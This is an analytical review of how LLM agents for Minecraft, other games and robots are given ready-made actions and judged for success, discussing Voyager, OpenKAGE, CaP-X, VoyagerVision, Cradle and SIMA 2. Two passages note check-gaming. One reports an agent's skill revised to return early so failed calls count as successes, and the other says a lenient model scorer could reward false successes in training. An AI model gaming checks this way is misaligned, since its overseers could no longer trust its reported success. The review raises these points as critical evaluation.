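GPT-4 chose Voyager's tasks under eight numbered rules, which Wang and colleagues included "so that the proposed task is achievable and verifiable". The eighth rule begins, "Tasks that require information beyond the player's status to verify should be avoided." It also bans placing, building, planting and trading by forbidding proposals that start with the words for these actions.

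The rule gives two examples of bad tasks, placing four torches and digging a hole two blocks long, one wide and two deep. They are bad because the judge's report lists the names of nearby blocks but not their number or positions. "Torch" appears in the list whether there is one torch or four, and holes aren't listed.

The rule that such tasks "require visual confirmation from the screen" isn't strictly true, because one of the Mineflayer functions in Voyager's prompt returns the block at any position. Four calls to it would show whether the four blocks of the hole were gone, and counting torch blocks before and after would check the torch task. The game software had this information, but the general-purpose report left it out. Using it would have meant writing a separate check for each task, which Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

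A program could list every block in a structure and still be unable to tell whether it was a house, because houses can have almost any shape. Someone has to decide what counts as a house, which is a separate problem from being unable to see the structure.

There were other reasons for the exclusions besides verification. The judge could have checked trading, since a purchase from a villager would show up in the inventory, but the functions listed for GPT-4 include none for trading. Another rule forbids shelters because the agent should explore and not stay in one place. The instructions that GPT-3.5 followed when asking itself questions describe building tasks as "too hard for me to do". Wang and colleagues might have excluded building even if they had a perfect judge.

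The prompts are also partly inconsistent. Planting is on the list of forbidden tasks, but the judge's instructions include a planting example and a note that nearby blocks can help with placing. These may be left over from an earlier version with fewer restrictions. The published pseudocode has no step that rejects a forbidden proposal, so the exclusions depended on GPT-4 following its instructions.

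The excluded activities are a large part of what people do in Minecraft. *MCU* (2023), a framework for evaluating Minecraft agents, includes building and trading among its 3,452 short tasks, along with combat, crafting, tool use and animal care. Voyager's results cover the part of the game in which success means having an item. They don't show how well GPT-4 would have judged other tasks, and the rule suggests that Wang and colleagues didn't expect it to judge them well.

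### People as judges for building

People did some of GPT-4's work when Voyager built its house and its portal, a frame of blocks that takes the player to another part of the game's world. A person acting as the judge looked at the half-built structure and described its faults, and GPT-4 revised the program from the previous round. Wang and colleagues call this feedback essential for correcting some spatial details, because Voyager could not see what it had built. A person could also take over the choice of tasks, which was otherwise automatic, and set the building steps one at a time.

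The structures in the demonstration improved over successive designs, which is good evidence that GPT-4 could write code to build them when someone told it what to fix. The demonstration is much weaker evidence about self-directed learning, because Wang and colleagues give no success rate and people supplied what Voyager otherwise had to supply for itself.

Wang and colleagues relied on people rather than images because the version of GPT-4 available to them accepted only text. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extends Voyager with screenshots to address this limit, but screenshots introduce perception errors that Voyager's written reports avoided.

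### What happened without the judge

Voyager usually averaged 63 different items. That number fell by 73% when the judge was removed, which would leave about 17. AutoGPT, which also had no judge, averaged 19. So without the judge, the rest of Voyager's design seems to have helped little in this test.

The 73% comes from the 2023 version of the paper. The main result changed from 3.3 times as many items as earlier methods to 3.1 times when Wang and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

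Part of the 73% is a matter of budget. With no verdict to end a task early, every task took four iterations, so the limit of 160 iterations left room for 40 tasks. If every task had produced exactly one new item, the agent would have found 40 items at most, and this cap alone would account for half of the loss. (The real share could be larger or smaller, because some tasks produce several new items and others none.)

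Unnecessary rounds can also do harm. If a bot has already made a pickaxe and then runs a revised version of the same program, it may use up its remaining planks on a second pickaxe. The revised program may be worse than the original.

The rest of the loss could have several causes. Besides telling the agent when to move on, the judge wrote the critiques, decided which programs entered the library, and sorted tasks into the completed and failed lists that GPT-4 used to propose the next task. Wang and colleagues emphasise the decision to move on or try again, which fits the budget arithmetic, but they removed all these functions at once, so their test can't isolate the effect of that decision.

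Voyager concludes that self-verification was the most important type of feedback, ahead of error messages and messages from the game. The comparison is a little unfair to the others, because removing the error messages only took text out of a prompt, while removing self-verification also made every task run for all four rounds. A fairer test would have kept the verdict on whether the task had succeeded and removed only the critique.

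Wang and colleagues tested Voyager with GPT-4 as the judge and with no judge, but not with a worse judge. Even when they used the weaker GPT-3.5 to write programs, they kept GPT-4 for judging them and choosing tasks. With a judge that was wrong one time in ten, Voyager might have found slightly fewer items or far fewer, depending on how often later programs called faulty ones the judge had accepted. The 73% drop without a judge doesn't show how large this loss would be, because a missing verdict wastes rounds, while a wrong one can put broken programs in the library.

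Reflexion used the same GPT-4 judge as Voyager and still made no tools, so the judge alone was not enough. Reflexion's only task was to collect as many items as possible, and you can't tell from an inventory whether that task is complete. GPT-4 could still offer a critique, but judging the task a success would have changed very little, since Reflexion had no library to store the program in and no next task to move on to.

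AutoGPT, which divided its goal into smaller ones, made iron tools even though it accepted any program that ran without an error. A crude check on small, concrete tasks therefore took an agent further than a much better check on an open-ended task. Wang and colleagues did not test AutoGPT with Voyager's judge, a test that would have shown what the judge adds when the tasks are already small enough to check.

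## What happens when the ready-made actions are taken away?

Agents usually do worse without ready-made actions, but strong models can make up much of the loss if they can see what went wrong and try again. The clearest evidence comes from a robotics benchmark that tested the same models on the same tasks with several sets of functions. In the closest Minecraft test, Yuan and colleagues rebuilt Voyager on the bare API. This is weaker evidence because they didn't also run Voyager with its primitives, so we can't tell how much worse it did without them.

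### Four agents on the bare API

Yuan and colleagues had four kinds of agent play Minecraft for 30 game days on hard difficulty. Each kind had ten runs of three agents, and each agent played alone in its own copy of the same world. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote all the programs.

The planner-only agent is the simplest and has no skill library. It sets a goal each morning, writes programs all day and keeps nothing overnight. The rebuilt Voyager kept its automatic task proposals, four rounds per task, model judge and skill library. Echo, another published Minecraft agent that the researchers rebuilt, stores each successful task as a structured record and proposes the next task by analogy with earlier ones. An OpenKAGE agent reviews its day at dawn and records lessons and skills. Its two teammates can call its skills from the next morning, and every two days a model merges the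 three agents' lessons into a shared store.

| Agent | Reached diamond tools | Obtained obsidian | Entered the Nether | Deaths per agent | Deaths repeating an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-only | 16 of 30 | none | none | 27.9 | 15.1 |
| Voyager, rebuilt | 1 of 30 | none | none | 228.9 | 203.1 |
| Echo, rebuilt | 26 of 30 | none | none | 73.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenKAGE | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 16.2 | 7.4 |

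Obsidian is a hard rock that forms where water meets lava. Players need it to build a portal to the Nether, and only a diamond pickaxe can mine it, so the middle columns measure progress beyond diamond tools.

The rebuilt Voyager could still make basic tools without the primitives. In nine of its ten runs the best tools were iron, and 25 of the 27 agents in those runs had them, on average within the first four game days. The agents then made no further progress for almost four weeks, despite many attempts. Each ran about 67 programs per game day, or roughly 2,000 in all, compared with a limit of 160 in the original experiments. But they died about once every nine programs, and nearly nine deaths in ten had the same cause as an earlier one and happened within 16 blocks of it.

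### The argument for removing primitives

Yuan and colleagues deliberately removed the primitives. They take learning to mean working out general skills from many attempts, and they think of an agent's progress as the distance between what it can do at the start and the most it could ever learn to do. A primitive such as mineBlock raises the starting point without raising the end point, so the agent has less to learn, and it is harder to distinguish what the agent learned from what it was given.

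This is a good reason to remove primitives from a test of learning, but not from an agent used to do a job, because someone who wants iron gains nothing from making the agent rediscover mining. The argument also has no obvious stopping point. Mineflayer's route-finding packs a long routine into one call, just as mineBlock does, so the same reasoning would justify removing it, and then the next call down, until only key presses were left.

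Yuan and colleagues stopped well before that. Their agents could still request a route to any position, look up recipes and the items each block drops, and start close combat or shooting with a single call each. The OpenKAGE agents could also use all three functions that mineBlock calls to find, read and collect blocks, although the last is listed as being for a small batch. An agent could therefore recreate most of mineBlock in about three lines.

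That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that agents received no composite ability except a function for waiting. The agents actually lost craftItem, smeltItem, and placeItem's search for a solid block to build against. They may also have lost the helpful messages that Voyager's primitives returned, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

### Why the rebuilt Voyager did so badly

Comparing the new result with the original one doesn't establish that Voyager depended on its primitives and collapsed without them, because the language model, the difficulty, the length of play and the instructions also changed. The original result also comes from too few runs to serve as a baseline. Voyager reached diamond tools in one run of three, and an agent that succeeds in only one run in 30 on average would do at least that well in about 10% of sets of three runs.

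Rebuilding Voyager may have hurt its performance, since agents could lose time on the fixed first task. Yuan and colleagues also left out the questions and answers about the game that GPT-3.5 wrote for the original. This omission probably mattered less, because newer models know Minecraft well. They compared the rebuilt Voyager with their own system, whose instructions they had written specifically for this interface. They acknowledge these limits and say that their comparison does not cover the original Voyager.

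Echo's result is the best reason to doubt that the interface was the main problem. The rebuilt Echo had the same functions as the rebuilt Voyager and used the same software to write and judge its programs, yet 26 of its 30 agents reached diamond tools. The two differed in how they chose tasks and what they remembered of their successes, but Echo also received more help. Yuan and colleagues found that Echo kept proposing the same kind of task with a different material, so they added a rule that each new task must go beyond the success it was modelled on. This rule pushes an agent directly towards better tools. Voyager had no such rule and might have progressed beyond iron with one.

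The planner-only agents provide similar evidence. More than half of them reached diamond tools with no primitives and no library, while GPT-4 with both did so in one run of three. Much of the difference could come from the number of attempts, because a planner-only agent ran nearly 1,200 programs. Still, a 2026 model can evidently reach diamond tools using Mineflayer's own calls and no stored programs, so Wang and colleagues' primitives are no longer required for that goal.

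### What the agents stored instead

The OpenKAGE agents started with smaller actions than Voyager and, as one would expect, learned skills that Voyager never needed. They wrote programs to dig a staircase down through rock, fill and empty a bucket, and seal themselves into a shelter for the night. On its second day, one agent wrote a skill for climbing back to the surface. By day 30 the skill had run without an error 114 times, and the agent's teammates had called it 81 times. Many of the OpenKAGE programs deal with the terrain itself, whereas Voyager's printed skills mostly put supplied functions in the right order.

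Whether such skills led to better tools is less clear. Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison between OpenKAGE and the planner-only agent with three more language models:

| Language model | Planner-only agents with diamond tools | OpenKAGE agents with diamond tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| hy4-preview | 29 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
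| Kimi-K3 | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

With two of the four models, the agents that kept skills and memories reached diamond tools less often than those that forgot everything each night. OpenKAGE did better at the later step of obtaining obsidian. Some of its agents managed this with each model, but none of the 120 planner-only agents did. OpenKAGE agents also died less often on average with all four models.

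The stored programs can't account for all of this, because OpenKAGE also keeps written lessons and a diary of places and events. When the researchers removed the programs and the written lessons together, 15 of 30 agents reached diamond tools and none obtained obsidian, about the same as the planner-only agents. They never removed the programs alone. Removing only the diary also left no agent with obsidian, so the deepest goals seem to have needed several parts of the system at once. But only six of 30 agents obtained obsidian with the full system, so the absence of successes after a removal could be partly bad luck.

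The 94% success rate for calls to teammates' skills adds little, since it counts every call that returned without an error. Maintenance can even raise this rate without making a skill more useful. One skill for placing a block sometimes raised an error because there was nothing underneath to build on, so its author revised it to return early in that case. The next 14 calls all counted as successes, but any that returned early would have placed nothing, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how many did. Other repairs look more solid, such as one that made a shelter-building skill accept a position in a different format.

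### Minecraft through the screen and keyboard

All four of those agents still relied on Mineflayer. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) did without it in *VistaWise*, where their agent plays the ordinary desktop version of Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. They argue that an agent built on Mineflayer may not work in other environments, since many offer no such software, and that a single call for chopping logs leaves the language model too little to decide.

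To chop a tree, VistaWise passes the screen image to an object detector, a small neural network that draws a box around each thing it recognises. The researchers trained it on fewer than 500 labelled frames from gameplay videos. The software estimates distance from box size, so it treats a trunk as within reach once its box is wide and tall enough. The language model receives the box positions, relevant facts about what each tool can mine or make, and prompting questions such as whether the crosshair needs to be aligned further. It then picks a function and fills in the numbers. PyAutoGUI, a Python library for automating desktop programs, moves the mouse or presses the key.

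Fu and colleagues wrote the functions in their "skill library" themselves, modelling them on how people play, so this report calls them primitives. The language model supplies only the numbers the functions use. Some functions press one key or drag the mouse, and others combine several movements to craft an item.

VistaWise obtained diamonds in 33% of its attempts, compared with 25% for the best earlier agent that used no API. This result isn't comparable with the OpenKAGE figures, which count diamond tools over 30 game days under different conditions. Although most attempts failed, VistaWise shows that an agent can complete the long chain from wood to diamond without an exact readout or route-finding. It still depended on people to label the frames, choose which box sizes count as close, collect facts about the game and write a prompt for each task. This took much less work than building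 Mineflayer must have, but most of it would have to be repeated for another game.

A learned controller is another substitute. It is a neural network that turns screen images into mouse and keyboard actions, and its designers train it on recordings of play instead of writing out each movement. VPT, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their comparison, learned from a huge collection of online gameplay videos. STEVE-1 extended it with information from task descriptions and videos of tasks. In later systems, such as JARVIS-1, a language model that can read images makes the long-term plan and a controller carries it out. The controller then does roughly what mineBlock did for Voyager. When the plan calls for a log, the controller aims the view and holds down the attack button.

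Fu and colleagues object that these systems can need millions of training examples. They also argue that a controller working from the whole image takes in a lot of irrelevant detail, which makes its mouse and keyboard actions unstable. Their own result supports the first objection. It is weaker evidence about how good a controller can become with enough data, because the lead of 33% to 25% reflects the planning and the supplied facts as much as the movements.

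### Robots at four levels of help

A robot has no equivalent of Mineflayer's ready-made actions unless somebody builds one. Before a program can tell a robot arm to pick up a cup, it needs software that finds the cup in a camera image, works out where the cup is in space, and converts the desired hand position into joint angles.

Researchers have been asking language models to write robot programs since the early 2020s, an approach known as Code as Policies after one of the first papers. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the VistaWise team) reports that early researchers gave their models hand-tuned functions, such as stack_objs_in_order. A model can build a tower with a single call to that function, so, as with Voyager, an observer can't tell how much of the work the model did.

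Fu and colleagues built a benchmark to answer this question. They tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, including lifting a cube, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg and passing an object from one arm to another. Each model made 100 attempts at each task at each level of help. In the basic version, the model writes one program per attempt and cannot retry.

| Level | Information about objects | Functions | Examples of how to use low-level functions |
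|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Exact positions from the simulator | High-level | not needed |
| S2 | Camera images, with errors | High-level | not needed |
| S3 | Camera images, with errors | Low-level | yes |
| S4 | Camera images, with errors | Low-level | no |

With the high-level functions, a program to lift a red cube is short. It asks for a good way to grip "red cube", sends the hand there, closes the gripper and raises the arm. With the low-level functions, the program has to do the following:

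```
mask   = outline of "red cube" in the camera image
grips  = possible grips, from the mask and the distance image
grip   = the best one, converted from the camera's coordinates to the room's
angles = joint angles that put the hand at that grip
move the joints to those angles, close the gripper, raise the arm
```

A mistake in the third line sends the gripper to an empty part of the table, even if everything else is correct. But S3 and S4 are still far from raw motor control, because one trained network outlines the object, another suggests the grips, and a solver finds the joint angles. These functions are "low-level" compared with the others, and Mineflayer's own calls are "bare" in a similar relative sense.

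Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. The drop between S1 and S2 comes from losing the exact readout, since the functions stay at the same level of detail. The drop between S2 and S3 comes from losing the high-level functions, which had covered both seeing and moving. No Minecraft study described so far separates these two effects. The result suggests that each kind of support matters separately, and that an agent with perfect functions would still do worse with poor information. Faulty code explains only part of the decline at the lower levels, because many programs ran to the end and the robot still failed the task.

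None of the models matched programs written by people. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote programs with the same functions and succeeded in 88.5% of attempts on average, which shows that the functions are good enough for the tasks. But they could test and repair their programs, while each model had to get its program right the first time, so the comparison overstates the gap in ability.

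High-level functions also limit how a model can plan. When one model had to wipe up a brown spill with low-level functions, it first asked a vision model to point at the spill, then outlined the area around that point, with "stain" and "brown liquid" as fallback search terms. A fixed function for finding objects doesn't allow such a plan. Fu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should mainly test models on low-level functions, so that a good score reflects the model's reasoning. Yuan and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion about learning in Minecraft.

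### How feedback made up for missing functions

In a second set of tests, the models could try again. After each program, they saw its printed output and any error messages, then wrote another to continue from where the robot had left off, without the scene being reset. Most models succeeded more often this way. Some printed estimated positions to check their work, for example by comparing the heights of two cubes to see whether one was on top of the other.

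A written description of the scene helped further. A vision-language model compared the images from before and after each program and reported what had changed and whether the task seemed complete. When Gemini-3-Pro got the same feedback at both levels, it could do about as well with low-level functions as with high-level ones, so feedback seems to have made the high-level functions largely unnecessary for this model on these tasks. With feedback and low-level functions, it also did better than it had with high-level functions and a single attempt, though that comparison is uneven because retries would help at any level.

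Fu and colleagues then built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that adds a skill library. They gathered every successful program the 12 models had written at S3, extracted the functions the models had defined themselves, and had Gemini-3-Pro pick out the ones that kept recurring. Eight of the nine functions in the resulting library do geometry, such as turning a distance image into points in space or dividing a straight path into short steps. Only one contains advice about handling objects, which is to prefer gripping them from above.

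This library is very different from Voyager's, because it has no program for lifting a cube and the researchers built it in one pass instead of letting it grow. It supplies geometry code that the models had been rewriting again and again, sometimes incorrectly. The researchers drew it from the same seven tasks they then used to test the agent, so the results may somewhat overstate its benefit. The agent also combined nine candidate programs at every turn. Fu and colleagues report separate results for Gemini-3-Pro as they added the scene descriptions, the library and the combined candidates. With all three, the agent did much better than with a single program that used low-level functions.

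With everything in place, CaP-Agent0 equalled or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks using only low-level functions, though it could retry and they could not. On two harder tasks in a simulated home, where the robot must first find the object and drive to it, the results over 25 attempts each were:

| Task | One program, low-level functions | CaP-Agent0 | Human-written program |
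|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a radio | 24% | 56% | 36% |
| Pick up a soda can | 32% | 72% | 72% |

The single program often drove too close to the radio and lost sight of it, or knocked the can over and had no plan for what to do next. CaP-Agent0 could back away for a better view or choose a new grip. But it averaged only 12% to 26% success on a broader set of 30 tasks in which the researchers swapped objects around or changed the instructions. The best of three robot-control networks trained on demonstrations scored 17% to 38% when objects moved but almost zero when the instructions changed, while CaP-Agent0 scored at least 14% with changed instructions.

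### Which supports could go after training

An exact readout can also be useful during training even if it is unnecessary later. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the programs that earned a reward. They used exact positions from the simulator during training because camera errors can make a correct program fail, and the training would then discourage good code. They then tested the model with cameras.

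With training, the model's success rate in simulation rose from 25% to 80% at lifting a cube and from 4% to 44% at stacking cubes. On a real arm, over 25 attempts at each task, it rose from 24% to 84% at lifting and from 12% to 76% at stacking. Before training, the model often moved straight to the cube's destination and opened the gripper without having picked anything up. A model can learn to order the steps correctly from a perfect readout and still use that skill without one. The high-level functions stayed in place throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that they could be removed too.

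For the agent's demonstrations on a real humanoid robot, the researchers restored some help. They supplied functions for converting between coordinate systems, because the models nearly always wrote these themselves and occasionally made mistakes. They also added single commands to move forward by one metre and to turn by 45 degrees. Pouring and inserting remained difficult, since a program that calls one whole movement after another can't easily correct its aim halfway through. Fu and colleagues propose letting the language model handle the plan and leaving such movements to a trained network, as JARVIS-1 does in Minecraft.

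## What happens when success must be judged from the screen?

Success checks are less reliable when they depend on the screen, and their mistakes are harder to trace. A check can fail because the image was misread or because it didn't show the necessary evidence. Researchers who stopped using the game's internal state have usually kept some other way to judge success, such as human raters or text that the game displays. By 2026 one model had finished a Pokémon game from screenshots, but progress in a well-known game is much easier to recognise than success at a task the agent has just invented.

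### What the readout supplied

Without the readout, an item's count is only a small number on its icon, and the player has to open a menu to see most of the inventory. Blocks behind a wall or behind the player aren't visible. A model working from images also has to estimate positions from how large things look.

The moment of success is also harder to identify. An inventory count changes when the bot picks up a log, but a picture of a player beside a campfire doesn't show whether the player meant to stop there. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested an agent in commercial games, which rarely expose their internal state. For many tasks, the researchers used software that reads on-screen text, such as pop-up messages. Their earlier tests counted a task as complete when the right words first appeared. In the newer tests, the words often had to stay for several seconds, and some tasks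 allowed only a few further actions, so an agent that opened the right menu by accident was less likely to pass. Where such a rule was hard to write, five people rated each video, because raters sometimes disagreed.

"Place four torches", a task that Voyager's instructions ruled out, shows how much depends on what the judge receives. A coded check needs only a few lines:

```
before  = number of torches on floors and walls in the area
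run the program
after   = number of torches on floors and walls in the same area
success = after - before >= 4
```

Somebody has to choose the area and know that Minecraft stores floor torches and wall torches as different blocks. The check then gives an exact answer whichever way the bot is facing. The table compares this check with two model judges. The errors are inferred from what each judge receives, not measured.

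| Judge | What it receives | How a failed attempt could pass | How a successful attempt could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded check | Torch counts before and after | Another player places the torches | The bot places them outside the area |
| Model reading Voyager's report | Names of nearby blocks and the final inventory | The bot places only one torch | The bot has spare torches left, and the model concludes that it placed none |
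| Vision-language model | One screenshot taken afterwards | Four torches from an earlier task are in view | One torch is behind the bot or around a corner |

The text judge would need only the two torch counts, but giving the visual judge enough information is harder. Screenshots from several angles would show more, but to take them the agent would have to walk to the right places and look in the right directions, so clumsy movement could then cause a wrong verdict.

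### Voyager with screenshots

Ethan Smyth and Alessandro Suglia gave Voyager a visual judge in *VoyagerVision* so that it could take on building tasks. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and included a screenshot in each of the three model calls, which propose tasks, write programs and judge results. A Mineflayer add-on took each screenshot from a virtual camera at the bot's head. For building tasks, they instructed the judge to rely mainly on the screenshot.

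As in Voyager, GPT-4o still received the exact inventory and a list of nearby blocks, and its programs moved the bot through Mineflayer. Smyth and Suglia also rewrote the instructions to encourage building, and to have the agent collect 16 blocks of dirt as scaffolding before each build and find a good viewpoint afterwards.

They tested five structures chosen in advance, each with five attempts in flat worlds and five in ordinary terrain. They then checked the judge's verdicts by hand.

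| Structure | Passed by the judge, flat worlds | Passed by the judge, ordinary worlds | Confirmed by hand, all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 blocks high | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Wall, 4 by 4 blocks | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Staircase, 3 blocks high | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Nether portal | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Three-tier pyramid | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 10 |

The judge passed 20 attempts, and 18 of them were real successes. Both false acceptances were pyramids, so half of the pyramids it passed were wrong. This may be because a pyramid's far side can't be seen from the front, but Smyth and Suglia don't say what was missing. With only 20 passes, the true share of false acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The table might not show a false rejection in an early round, because the agent could try again and pass later.

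Most failures happened because the agent didn't build what was asked, and the judge caught them. In ordinary terrain the agent often couldn't find flat ground or adapt its program to a slope. But a screenshot can look the same whether the agent failed to build something or built it out of view. In a worked example from the judge's instructions, the task is to build a pole and the screenshot shows none. The sample answer concludes that the bot either didn't build the pole or isn't standing where it can see it. It then recommends both building the pole and moving to where it is visible, which would produce a second pole if the first was behind the bot.

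When the agent chose its own building tasks, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations and succeeded at 39% of its building tasks. Smyth and Suglia present this as something the original Voyager could not do. However, they changed the instructions and added images at the same time, and did not test the building instructions without screenshots, so the experiment doesn't show how much the images contributed.

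In gathering tasks, the agent using GPT-4o without screenshots needed 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe, 19 for a stone one and 25 for an iron one. With screenshots, it needed 9, 19 and 27. Each version reached iron in two of three runs. Screenshots made no clear difference in these tasks, where the inventory already showed whether the agent had succeeded.

### Learning through the keyboard and mouse

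*Cradle* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed both the readout and the ready-made software interface. Its agent receives a video of the screen at two frames per second and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It still has a skill library. For example, when the adventure game Red Dead Redemption 2 displays a hint to hold the Tab key to view weapons, GPT-4o writes a short Python function that holds Tab, with a comment explaining its purpose.

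After each action in Cradle, GPT-4o looks at up to eight frames from the video and decides whether the action worked and whether the task is complete. This step, which Tan and colleagues call self-reflection, guides the next action but doesn't determine which skills enter the library. Cradle stores a new skill if its code is valid, its description has the right format and no other skill has the same name. A skill that presses the wrong key can therefore enter the library without ever having worked, although GPT-4o may rewrite it later.

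People judged the results, because the researchers had no general way to detect success across different games. Each task had five runs:

| Game | Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Follow a companion on horseback | 5 of 5 |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Hitch a horse to a post | 4 of 5 |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Protect a companion in a gunfight at night | 1 of 5 |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Search a house for supplies | 1 of 5 |
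| Stardew Valley, a farming game | Grow and harvest a parsnip | 4 of 5 |
| Stardew Valley | Buy seeds in town and return home | 1 of 5 |
| Cities: Skylines, a city-building game | Supply enough electricity | 5 of 5 |
| Cities: Skylines | Supply enough water | 1 of 5 |

The agent did best on tasks that didn't require precision. In Cities: Skylines it usually built roads in a closed loop, but it left small gaps between water pipes, and people don't move into areas without water. Its cities reached an average population of 450. When a person made up to three corrections to each city, the average rose to 850.

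These results also relied on help from the researchers. While GPT-4o generated a reply, Cradle paused the two games with the most movement. For Red Dead Redemption 2, Tan and colleagues supplied functions for turning, walking and shooting, and a longer one for following a companion or a marked path using the small map in the corner. An object detector drew boxes around likely targets, and another tool matched on-screen icons against stored pictures. A person had to prepare some of this for each game, much as Wang and colleagues prepared mineBlock for Minecraft.

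The SIMA Team instead trained a model to do the movements itself. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that takes video frames as input and controls the keyboard and mouse. It has no skill library, and learning changes the model itself. The success check therefore influences what the model learns from each attempt, whereas Voyager's check determined which programs to store.

The SIMA 2 agent practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not previously trained on, using tasks proposed by one Gemini model and scored by another. The scoring model watched a video of each attempt and gave it 0 to 100 points, with credit for finishing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The agent then trained on the scored attempts and tried again.

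Earlier visual checks often scored how well the images matched the wording of a goal, as MineDojo (Fan et al., 2022) did. Such a score may show that torches are in view without showing that there are four. A model that processes video of the whole attempt can in principle track each torch as the player places it.

It is unclear how accurately the Gemini scorer identifies success, because the SIMA Team report no accuracy figures. They adjusted its instructions until its scores on a small set of attempts agreed with people's preferences between pairs. But people can prefer one attempt to another even when both failed, so this agreement doesn't show that success begins at 50 points.

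The agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training, it passed them all and scored higher on average than experienced human players. The same scorer produced both the training signal and these results. If the scorer accepted an attempt in which the agent only stood near the fire, training would encourage standing there, and the reported score would rise. The agent could also outscore people without completing more tasks, because the scoring rewards directness.

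A second test gives better evidence. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini proposed, people instructed it step by step through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. The agent got much further than the version without this practice and built a shelter within an hour. That would be hard to explain if the scorer had mainly rewarded false successes. But SIMA 2 had not learned to play from this scorer alone, because it had already trained in other games on recordings of human play and on tasks with their own verification functions.

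### Putting game state back in

Several studies compare models with and without information from the game's software. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), models did better at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, when they received the layout as symbols taken directly from the game. For Super Mario Bros and Ace Attorney, the benchmark used OpenAI's model o3 to describe the screen in words. These descriptions helped less, and performance still depended mainly on how well the playing model understood images.

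This suggests that the readout is useful because it is exact, not because it is text. A test in *Cradle* supports that interpretation. Tan and colleagues adapted Voyager's method by replacing the state readout with GPT-4o's description of each image. On the riding task, this version succeeded in three of five runs, while a simpler agent that received the images succeeded in all five. The adapted version failed every run of the five harder tasks in the comparison. The model planning the route cannot recover details that a description leaves out, such as a doorway.

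*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) describes software that draws grid lines and coordinates over the game image before a model converts it to text. The coordinates make it easier to refer to a particular square, but the model still has to correctly identify what is in it.

Early results were very poor when models had no such help. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang and Griffiths, 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, giving them only the screen, a description of the controls and the overall objective. The best model completed 0.48% of the benchmark. Slow replies were part of the problem, but the best score was still only 1.6% in a version that paused the game while the model worked. These scores come from leading models in early 2025 and are no longer a good guide to what models can do from images.

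In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation tools or extra game data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with additional tools. The software that connected them to Pokémon, known as a harness, supplied a good deal of information. According to qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), a starter version of Anthropic's harness read the following from the game's memory:

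- the player's coordinates and money
- the badges won, which mark progress through the game
- the player's team of Pokémon
- the dialogue on the screen

The harness for Anthropic's public broadcasts also had a navigation tool and a second Claude model that reviewed the first one's notes. With that help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to get near the third badge. The blogger examined nine openly available Pokémon harnesses and found only one that relied entirely on screenshots. Their builders had mostly added coordinates because models couldn't reliably tell walls from open ground.

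Anthropic didn't publish its new harness or the number of attempts, so qingze wrote another harness to test the claim. It gave Fable 5 a screenshot, the model's own notes, and eight buttons as the only game controls. The game kept running while the model worked. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, though it was a single run that stopped after 2,000 decisions.

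The logs also showed how much Fable 5 knew about Pokémon beforehand. Before either event happened, it wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander and start a battle. In a follow-up in *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze had the model play an unfamiliar fan-made version for about the same number of turns. It made as much progress as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes and used the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with two and a half to three hours of progress and 264 uses in FireRed. With one run of each game, differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap, but prior knowledge had probably made up for weaknesses in navigating by sight.

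The same knowledge makes success easier to judge. A model with knowledge of FireRed can look for the on-screen message announcing a badge after it beats the first gym leader. An agent that sets itself the task of building a shelter in an unfamiliar game has no expected message to look for.

### Perception, control and judgement

Screen-only agents can fail because they misread the image, move badly or misjudge the result, and these mistakes can be confused with one another. To open a cabinet in Red Dead Redemption 2, the player has to hold the R key. If the agent sees the cabinet correctly and chooses the right key but releases it too early, the screen looks just as it would if R were the wrong key. Tan and colleagues point out that agents like Voyager avoid this problem because the game's software returns structured data or an error message.

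Sometimes the screen doesn't show whether an action succeeded. After a fight, for example, the agent has to pick up its gun, but the character's body can block the view of it. The agent may try several times without knowing whether it is too far away, facing the wrong way or already holding the gun. A better model judge wouldn't solve this from the same frame, because the frame doesn't contain the necessary information.

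The parsnip task separates failures of perception from failures of control more clearly. Two simpler agents sometimes watered the seed until it sprouted but never harvested it, because GPT-4o didn't recognise a ripe parsnip. Cradle did better partly because it kept a written summary of how many days it had watered the crop, so it could work out when the parsnip should be ready instead of relying on how it looked. For tasks with a predictable duration, a record of past actions can replace part of a visual check.

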